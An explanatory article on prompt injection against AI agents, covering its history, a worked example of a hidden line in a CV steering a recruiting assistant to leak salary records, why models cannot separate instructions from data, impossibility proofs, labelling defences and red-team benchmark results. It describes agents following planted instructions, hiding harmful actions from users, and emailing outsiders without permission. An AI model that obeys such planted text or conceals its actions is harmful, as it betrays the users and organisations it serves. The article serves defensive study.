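# Prompt injection and the cybersecurity of deployed AI agents: what the evidence shows about where harm arises

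## What an AI agent is and how prompt injection works

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text. An attacker writes something that the model will later take in, and the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the developer or user. In a chatbot, this usually produces a silly or misleading answer. An AI agent can do more damage because it is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, send messages, run code or make payments. Government bodies in Britain and the United States now publish advice on the problem. There is less agreement on how much of the harm so far comes from prompt injection and how much from stolen passwords, careless permissions and other familiar security failings.

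### How an agent runs

For years, people used the word "agent" to mean different things. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives more detail about the loop, describing an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt.

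The model only produces text. It cannot open a file, but it can write a request to open one in an agreed format. The surrounding software, called the harness, finds the request, opens the file, adds the contents to the text so far and runs the model again on the whole. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex CLI, runs on the programmer's own machine. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes its loop as the one all AI agents share. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning, while the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and decides when to stop.

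This accumulated text is the context, the single sequence that the model reads before each action. It holds the developer's rules (often called the system prompt), then the user's request, then whatever the tools return. According to ByteByteGo, when the user sends a follow-up message to Codex, the next prompt includes the entire history, including earlier tool outputs. A sentence from a web page read at the start of a job can therefore still be in the context much later, when the model chooses whether to send an email.

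Only some of the parties whose words enter an agent's context have the authority to instruct it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each carry a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order in an earlier version: platform, developer, user, then default guidelines, with untrusted data having no authority unless a higher level grants it. Untrusted content here means anything in the context written by a party with no authority to direct the agent, such as a web page or an email from a stranger. Developers train models to respect this ranking, but the software does not enforce it inside the context, where the rules and the stranger's email are both text.

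*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop, keeps state over several turns and carries out plans. The last two requirements make the definition stricter, and they matter for security. Filters on the input and output can cover a model that takes one input and gives one output, but an agent with long-term memory may store a planted instruction and act on it weeks later, in an unrelated session, when the document that carried it is gone.

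### Direct injection, jailbreaks and indirect injection

The first public examples involved a plain text service, not an agent. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that OpenAI's GPT-3 model, when told to translate a passage into French, would abandon the translation if the passage contained a contrary instruction. Warning the model in advance that the passage might contain tricks did not prevent this. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

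Others had found the flaw before him. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says that the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour, and published its account on 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) says Jon Cefalu made the report. Willison (2025) credits the phrase "prompt injection" to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who used it on 13 May 2022, before Willison's own post.

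Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president. These were all cases of direct prompt injection, in which the person using the system types the hostile instruction. Under NIST's definition, the application appends the user's instructions to higher-trust instructions from its designer, and the attack works if the model follows the user's instructions instead.

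People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user persuades the model to break its own rules, for example to give advice that its maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) objected to treating the two terms as interchangeable. On his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. Without that combination, he does not count an attack as prompt injection. A successful jailbreak defeats the policy of the company that made the model, while a successful injection can rob the person using the application.

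Sources disagree about whether prompt injection includes jailbreaking. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used threat catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the term only to instructions placed in external content. A percentage labelled "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaks or exclude everything a user typed. The techniques also overlap because, as NIST points out, an attacker can put the wording of a jailbreak inside a web page.

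OpenAI's narrower usage matches what *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) called indirect prompt injection. According to the paper, researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was the user. But a model that fetches web pages or reads email takes in text written by people who have no access to the system, and any of them can include instructions in that text. An attacker can leave the text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, send it by email, plant it in shared code, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. The victim is often the user, who asked for something innocent. The paper demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on GPT-4 applications built for the study.

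### A CV with a hidden sentence

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C imagines a system that uses a language model to judge whether a CV meets an employer's requirements. Suppose the developer has instructed the model to compare each CV with the job description and return a score with reasons. A recruiter uploads forty CVs and asks for a ranking. One applicant has added an instruction for any machine reading the CV to approve the candidate, written in white text on the white page so that human readers won't see it.

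The harness extracts the text from the file without its colour, so the white line now looks like every other line. It places the text in the context, after the rules and the recruiter's request, and runs the model. The context now contains two instructions about this applicant, one from the developer and one from the applicant. If the output follows the developer's instruction, the applicant gets the score the CV deserves and nobody notices anything. The harness records a top score if the output follows the applicant's instruction instead, and the recruiter sees the applicant at the top of the list, perhaps with some plausible reasons for the score.

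The applicant had no account on the system and exploited no bug in the harness, which worked as its programmers intended. Greshake and colleagues found that text hidden from the user on a web page could steer a real product, Bing Chat, when it read that page from the browser's sidebar. The injected line can also be subtler than a direct command. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world attacks it sees increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by a plausible story. An applicant might, for example, write a line that passes for a note from a colleague.

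So far the harm is slight. An unqualified person gets an interview, and the interviewer finds out.

Suppose the employer gives the assistant two more tools: access to personnel files, so that it can compare applicants with existing staff, and an email account, so that it can write to candidates. An attacker can now use the hidden line to request salary records and name an outside address to send them to. If the model follows the line, it outputs a request for the records, and the harness fetches them with the recruiter's access and adds them to the context. The model then outputs a request to email them to the outside address, and the harness sends the message. The attacker has gained the use of the assistant's tools without writing a more sophisticated injection. David C puts the potential impact at the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This is a sensible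 way to assess the risk because it does not depend on guessing how often the model will follow injected instructions.

NIST sorts the possible damage into three kinds, and the recruiter could suffer any of them. A false score violates integrity, the leaked salaries violate privacy, and a line that gives the model an endless task before it can score anybody attacks availability. Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 how an assistant that both reads and sends email can also pass the hostile text to other people's assistants, so that it spreads like a computer worm.

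Willison (2025), in the post series *Prompt injection*, attributes data theft to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The scoring assistant began with only exposure to untrusted content. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discusses in the series, widens external communication to include changing anything, such as deleting a file. It advises that an unsupervised agent have at most two of the three properties in a session. Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta labelling one of the pairs "safe", since an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm without seeing private data. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that the rule's private-data property also covers access to any sensitive system. Meta also changed the label for the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

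### The ordinary vocabulary of security

Most of the terms security engineers use for such cases predate language models. A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system; the recruiter's assistant needs one to open the personnel database. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires, and the employer ignored it by letting an assistant that scores CVs read salaries. Exfiltration is sending data out of a system without authorisation, such as sending those salaries to an outsider.

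The assistant in the second version of the story is also a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its privileges for a person who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that any fix will be complete, so he recommends putting most of the effort into deterministic controls, which are safeguards that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. For example, a mail server could block every message from the assistant to an address that doesn't belong to a registered candidate, however persuasive the CV was, although a registered candidate could still ask for the file.

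Attackers have other ways to reach the same database. They may buy a recruiter's stolen password, find the database open to the internet, or exploit a known flaw that the employer has not patched. In a supply-chain attack, they go through software or services that the victim already trusts, for example by slipping malicious code into a package that the assistant's developer installs. These and excessive permissions are ordinary weaknesses, meaning faults that security professionals knew about before language models existed. For this reason, NIST advises securing the whole AI system, including its software, networks and storage as well as the model.

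### One claim with two readings

The claim at issue is that ordinary weaknesses, not prompt injection, have caused most of the real harm so far. It can mean that when someone has lost data or money through an AI system, the attacker most often got in by a route such as a stolen credential or a poisoned package. It can also mean that ordinary controls, such as least privilege, are the best way to reduce future harm.

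Records of actual breaches give some evidence about past harm from prompt injection, but they are hard to interpret. An agent that leaks a file after an injection uses access it legitimately has, so file access logs may look normal. David C advises operators to consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. Without such logs, an investigator could easily miss the injected text that caused the leak. There may also be few recorded breaches because there have been few targets. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, when many websites had come to rely on databases. David C warns of a similar wave if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

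Even if injection had caused most of the losses, the remedy would still be to limit what a deceived agent can reach, if training cannot eliminate the vulnerability. To that end, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends minimal access, a check of every tool call against the user's own authorisation, and human approval for payments and data exports. Chu argues, however, that attacks on agents can do harm through a combination of actions that are each authorised, and a check on single actions will pass every one of them. Tight permissions also limit what an agent can usefully do. A recruiter may well want an assistant that reads mail from strangers, consults internal files and writes back, and that job needs all three of the properties that Meta advises against combining without supervision.

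Some incidents have more than one cause. If the hidden line in the CV gets the salary records out, one investigator may record the incident as prompt injection, because that is how the attacker took control, while another may record it as excessive permission, because a CV scorer had no need to read salaries. Both would be correct, so if a tally allows only one cause for each breach, whether it supports or weakens the claim will depend on who classifies the incident.

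## Why models cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack that can be completely prevented. Websites use SQL, a language, to send commands to their databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever the customer types into an SQL command. The programmer expects an order number, but if an attacker types a number followed by more SQL, the database runs the attacker's SQL along with the programmer's. A single form field handled this way can let an attacker read or change the site's whole database.

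A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the customer's text apart. The programmer writes the command in advance with a blank for the order number, and the database determines what the command does without using the text that will fill the blank. Whatever the customer types is only compared with the order numbers on file, so a piece of SQL typed into the form matches no order. The protection covers every input, including new kinds of attack, because it does not depend on recognising an attack.

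### One sequence of tokens

David C argues that a language model has no equivalent of that blank. The model takes in its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The developer's rules and a stranger's email both feed into that calculation. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can enforce the division between them, but a model has no such division to enforce. Training the model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking the stranger's text as data, can make an attack less likely to work, but neither creates that division. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

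The phrase "inherently confusable deputy" describes the same problem in terms of authority. The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to check that whoever made a request has the right to make it, which works if the program can trace the request to a person. A model computes its output from the entire context, so when it outputs a request to email a file, the harness cannot determine whether the user's sentence or a stranger's produced it. David C advises organisations that could not tolerate an occasional successful attack to consider whether a language model suits the job at all.

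The text that reaches a chat model contains special markers showing where the user's message or a tool's output begins, and a model trained on next-token prediction could in principle learn to act according to those markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of four open models to see how far the models had learned to do this. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers in turn, so that the same words appeared as a developer's rules, a user's message, a tool's output, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every marker, the classifier could learn only from the markers' effect on that activity.

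The researchers next took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. The classifier, which reads the models' internal representations, still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20%. In these models, sounding like a user affected the representation more than the label did. The classifier's scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempted data thefts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish the roles better. Still, the experiment supports David C's conclusion with evidence that the next-token argument does not provide.

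### Agents have to act on what they read

Even if a model could tell perfectly who wrote every word in its context, its developer would still have to decide which instructions from strangers the agent should follow. Ignoring all of them would break many products. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to fix a bug described in a report from a member of the public. The report explains how to reproduce the fault and asks for a particular change. The agent must follow some of these instructions to do its job, but if it followed all of them, it would install any software the reporter recommended.

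Some attacks contain no instruction that an agent should always ignore. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real but not if the sender made it up, and the wording may be the same either way. The researchers generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Those detectors look for words typical of attacks, which the emails did not contain.

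Agents can also follow requests they shouldn't when there is no attacker. In another of the paper's tests, a colleague's email thread contained both a task the agent had permission to do and a request to write to an outsider, which it didn't have permission to do. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user's instructions added that external messages needed approval, the figure fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Much of the problem in this test therefore came from users not stating the limits of the agent's authority.

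Even accurate, relevant content can serve an outsider's purpose. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), text planted by a seller led an assistant to promote the seller's product to simulated users. The text didn't change any facts about the product or give the assistant new permissions.

### Persuasion in place of commands

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI describes how attackers turned to social engineering. Early attackers could put instructions for AI agents in a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow them. As models became less suggestible, attackers began to give plausible reasons for their instructions. The post reproduces an email that outside researchers reported as a 2025 attack on ChatGPT. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Its short to-do list mixes ordinary tasks with one that involves finding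 an employee's name and address in the inbox. Further down, the email states that the assistant has full authority to submit those details to a compliance system, and it specifies where to send them.

The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. The user in that test had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might be relevant to the process for new employees, so the request encouraged the agent to follow leads in the emails. The figure applies to that one email and request, not to social engineering against ChatGPT in general.

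OpenAI compares catching such an email to detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to expose it. It likens an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds, whose employer expects some customers to lie and so limits the refunds the worker can give. David C gives similar advice but attributes the problem to the way models process text, which greater intelligence would not change. OpenAI puts more weight on judgement, and expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. It also reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. This is some evidence that training helps, but it leaves out any attacks that succeeded unnoticed.

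An attacker can rehearse against a model thousands of times in private. A fraudster gets only a few attempts at a human clerk before someone becomes suspicious, and what fools one clerk may not fool the next. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used an automated attacker to refine emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best emails then worked unchanged on three other models in 63% to 93% of cases.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

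Several papers from 2026 turn these arguments into theorems. The simplest, by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, formalises the refund email. Suppose the agent has exactly the same information in two situations, but the approval is genuine in one and forged by an attacker in the other. The agent cannot distinguish the two situations, so it pays with the same probability *p* in both. It wrongly pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

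This proof does not depend on tokens, so a human clerk who had only the email would face the same choice. It stops applying once the agent can look up the approval in the company's own records, because the two situations then look different. The paper states that such indistinguishable pairs need not exist in every deployment. It predicts that they will become more common as agents gain autonomy, but the theorem does not establish this.

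*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) defines a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its security decisions, such as whether to call a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. Rewriting a request in an unusual alphabet or adding a string of meaningless characters should not change those decisions.

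The argument begins with the embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. An ordinary model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs, and trusted and untrusted text share most of their vocabulary. Between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of developers' prompts also occurred in users' messages. Let *D* measure how far apart the model's representations of trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when they never overlap. If both sources are equally common, the best possible guess about which one a representation came from is wrong with probability ½(1 − *D*), which is zero only when there is no overlap. The untrusted text must also reach the part of the calculation that selects the next action, or the agent could not use what it reads. The model's only remaining protection is what it has learned from examples, and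 training can cover only a finite number of the endless ways to encode the same meaning.

Good behaviour on the training examples therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour on everything else. Pant and colleagues go further and call perfect prevention impossible, but their proof does not justify the step from "cannot guarantee" to "fails". The property they define is also not the same as resistance to prompt injection, because a model would satisfy the definition if it gave the same refusal to every request, or if it obeyed every stranger's orders however they were encoded. In the paper's experiment, two small open models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques, although the wording and length of their answers changed. The theorem is compatible with those results, but it would be equally compatible with a model that failed half the time, because it gives no estimate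 of how often failures occur.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on defences that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. No rewriter can leave every safe prompt unchanged, turn every unsafe prompt into a safe one, and also be continuous, meaning that very similar prompts receive very similar rewrites. In the proof, every prompt has a danger score that changes smoothly, and a prompt is safe if its score is below some threshold. A gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one must reach a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold. The rewriter leaves the safe prompts leading up to it unchanged, so continuity forces it to leave that prompt unchanged too. Because a prompt at the threshold is not safe, the rewriter has failed to make every unsafe prompt safe.

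A computer has checked the proof, and its conclusion holds under its assumptions. But the proof guarantees only that a prompt on the border of being unsafe gets through. Proving that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through requires the further assumption that the danger score rises steeply enough near the border. Real prompts are also strings of separate symbols, so applying the main theorem to them requires filling the gaps between prompts mathematically. The paper's alternative is a separate result for finite sets, which shows that a rewriter that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one, and so lose information. The main theorem does not cover filters that reject suspicious prompts, because they are not continuous. It also does not cover training, checks on the model's output or human review, so it excludes much of what developers would use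 in practice.

These results do not rule out a guarantee enforced from outside the model. Pant and colleagues' result does not cover systems in which separate software authorises each tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that injections are harmless if, once the agent has read any untrusted content, a monitor blocks every tool an injection could call.

### Labelling the source inside the model

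Pant and colleagues also exempt models whose architecture carries a label of origin that an attacker cannot forge. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) had already built such an architecture, *ASIDE*, which gives each token two possible embeddings. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding, which is a list of numbers. If the same token appears in data, the model splits the list into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees. The surrounding software decides which version to use, so nothing written in an email can change that choice. The researchers made this change to six open models, then trained them on ordinary instruction-following examples that included no attacks.

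The rotation improved the models' ability to separate instructions from data by 12 to 44 percentage points on a standard measure, with little change in usefulness. Averaged over the six models, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. To check that the label was responsible, the team gave the planted words the embeddings of instructions instead of data, and the model obeyed them almost twice as often. Pant and colleagues cite *ASIDE* as an example of the separation that their theorem calls for, but a model can still fail to act on the label even though it reliably identifies the source of the text.

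The label may fade as the text passes through the model's successive layers of calculation. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) therefore add it again at every layer. They trained three models of up to 8 billion parameters to resist injections, and tested them against an attacker who could use the model's internal workings to search for an effective string of text. The attacks succeeded between 1.6% and 22.6% of the time, and success rates were 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with the next best labelling method. Kariyappa and Suh state that they offer no formal guarantee. Like *ASIDE*, their design has been tested only on single exchanges, whereas an agent may read dozens of documents during one job.

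Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, modify attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences a model's processing of the current one. Their design labels every token as coming from the developer, the model itself, the user or an untrusted source, and sharply reduces the influence of untrusted tokens on the user's tokens and the model's own. They report attack success rates near zero on four sets of attacks, compared with 17% to 33% for an unprotected Llama 3 model, and say that the design also withstands attackers with full access to the model.

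These results depend on how the researchers applied the labels. In the dataset they built for training and for one of the four tests, they marked only the planted instruction as untrusted and treated the surrounding document as permitted content. Software that could label text this precisely would already have found the attack. For real use, the paper suggests a simpler policy of marking all outside content as untrusted unless there is a structural reason to trust it. The coding agent would then give little weight to any part of the bug report, including the description of the bug. The researchers found no loss of general ability, but they tested it with open-ended requests, which do not measure how well the model can work from a document it has been trained to disregard.

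All three designs also need the software to know where each piece of text came from, which gets harder over a long job. An agent may summarise a web page in its notes and read the notes back an hour later. Zhang and colleagues' labelling scheme ranks the model's own earlier output above the user's messages, so an instruction the agent copied from the page into its notes would return with more authority than the user has.

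## Experiments that measure how often attacks succeed

To estimate how often a model will fail, which the impossibility proofs do not establish, researchers build a mock-up of an agent's job, put hostile text where the agent will read it, and count how often the agent follows the instructions in that text.

### How a test is built

A test needs a task from the user, a place for the attacker's text, an action the agent must not take, and a judge to decide whether the agent took it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a marketing email partly written by the attacker. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

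Dziemian and colleagues required the attacker's text to appear somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as a product review, an advertisement or a comment in shared code. They also chose forbidden actions that resemble the agent's assigned work, such as hiding a message while sorting email or adding a back door while fixing a bug. A model that refused only requests unrelated to its task would do badly on this test.

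Software can do most of the judging by comparing the agent's tool calls with the forbidden one. Software cannot easily detect whether the agent misled the user, so in most scenarios a second judge also scored the final reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria. An attack passed if it scored above 7 on every criterion. The researchers took that threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

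Many tests use a fixed list of attacks, which goes out of date as attackers write new ones. Once the list is public, developers can also train their models on it, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen those attacks before. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers have adapted to and broken some defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. They list AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for agents that call tools, among the benchmarks that are not regularly updated. AgentDojo also leaves out coding agents and agents that operate a screen, and it does not check whether the user could have noticed the attack.

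### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, ran a competition to write new attacks. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and some of the developers whose models were attacked. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were current in late 2025. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents that call tools, 15 were for coding agents, and 8 were for agents that look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

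Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. An attempt is one exchange with one model. Participants read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The published success rates are successes divided by all attempts, including drafts that nobody submitted.

Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate with more attempts, so participants had not run out of attacks when the competition closed.

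In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. An agent's log of tool calls would usually reveal a hijacking, but the logs are long and most users see only the final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also met the requirements for its reply in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. The headline rates therefore understate how often agents took the harmful action, and telling the user about a payment afterwards doesn't reverse it. Concealment can also keep real breaches out of the records, because a victim who reads a normal-looking reply has no reason to report one.

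Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who develops an attack against the most resistant model can thus expect it to work on many others, without knowing which one the victim uses. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Some of this transfer may come from participants adapting attacks that worked on one model for use on the next.

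The results only slightly support OpenAI's expectation that more intelligent models will resist manipulation better. Models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, tended to have lower attack success rates (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more than the model's general ability.

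Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack, knew which tool call they had to trigger, and could try again as often as they liked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. "Upper bound" is too strong, because the rates average over all participants, including beginners, and an expert with the same information would beat the average. Participants also couldn't follow up in the same conversation after the agent responded, as a patient attacker might.

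### Figures for 2026 models

Gray Swan continues to run competitions and build benchmarks from successful attacks. Developers now use them before releasing a model. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the benchmark and a later public Gray Swan challenge that paid bounties.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results on an enlarged version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose these attacks because they had worked on many models. Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

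| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models improved quickly. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Three months later, Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was less than a sixth of Fable 5's. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the table describes the previous generation.

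Figures from different dates aren't directly comparable. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. The newer report added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and for the first time it included cases in which a safety filter passes the request to an older model, so the 4.8% in the table does not mean that Opus 5 got worse.

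Comparing developers is also difficult. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison and chose which models to include. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions, saying that participants had tailored attacks to them. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their dedicated protections against injection, but tested the other models through public interfaces that may include such protections. This difference should work against Claude, so it cannot explain Claude's lead.

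*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT consultancy ctsd, gives failure rates in indirect scenarios of 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. Anthropic's report gives the same 4.8% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, so the 8.5% probably also counts 15 attempts on the same benchmark. If so, GPT-6 Astra was slightly more resistant than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that another model, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The success rate of indirect attacks was therefore 2.87%, hundreds of times the rate for direct ones. It is comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% only if both tests used the same attacks and allowed the same number of attempts.

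PromptArmor, an AI security company, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one to record a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses that others missed, but if its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks and failed only in this harder one.

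### Coding, screen control and browsing

The same model can resist attacks well in one kind of work and badly in another. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents calling tools, 3.1% on agents controlling a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when controlling a screen, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because the coding scenarios used real transcripts, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training.

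Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a much wider gap between coding and screen control. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts in a coding environment produced no successes. When the model controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. On Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 also succeeded less often in coding (0.3% within 15 attempts) than in screen control (4.1%).

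Other tests in the Fable 5.1 system card suggest the opposite. For coding and screen control, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained the coding version against older Claude models on the same scenarios later used to test the new ones. The browsing test used attacks first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. All results below are without the dedicated protections against injection.

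| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, successful attempts | Fable 5.1, scenarios broken | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Screen control, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 |

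Coding is now by far the weakest setting, most likely because the attacker improved rather than because of anything about coding itself. The two coding rows use the same models and scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the newer Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Shade's success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%. Because only the attacker changed, this is stronger evidence that tests go out of date than anything in the competition. Anthropic regards the newer Shade as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to have its advantages, since they usually cannot train on the system they plan to attack.

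The browsing figures, by contrast, may understate the risk, because the attackers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not revise them for the newer models. With Anthropic's strongest protections on, none of these attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of the 110 scenarios, but an attacker who had practised against those protections might do better.

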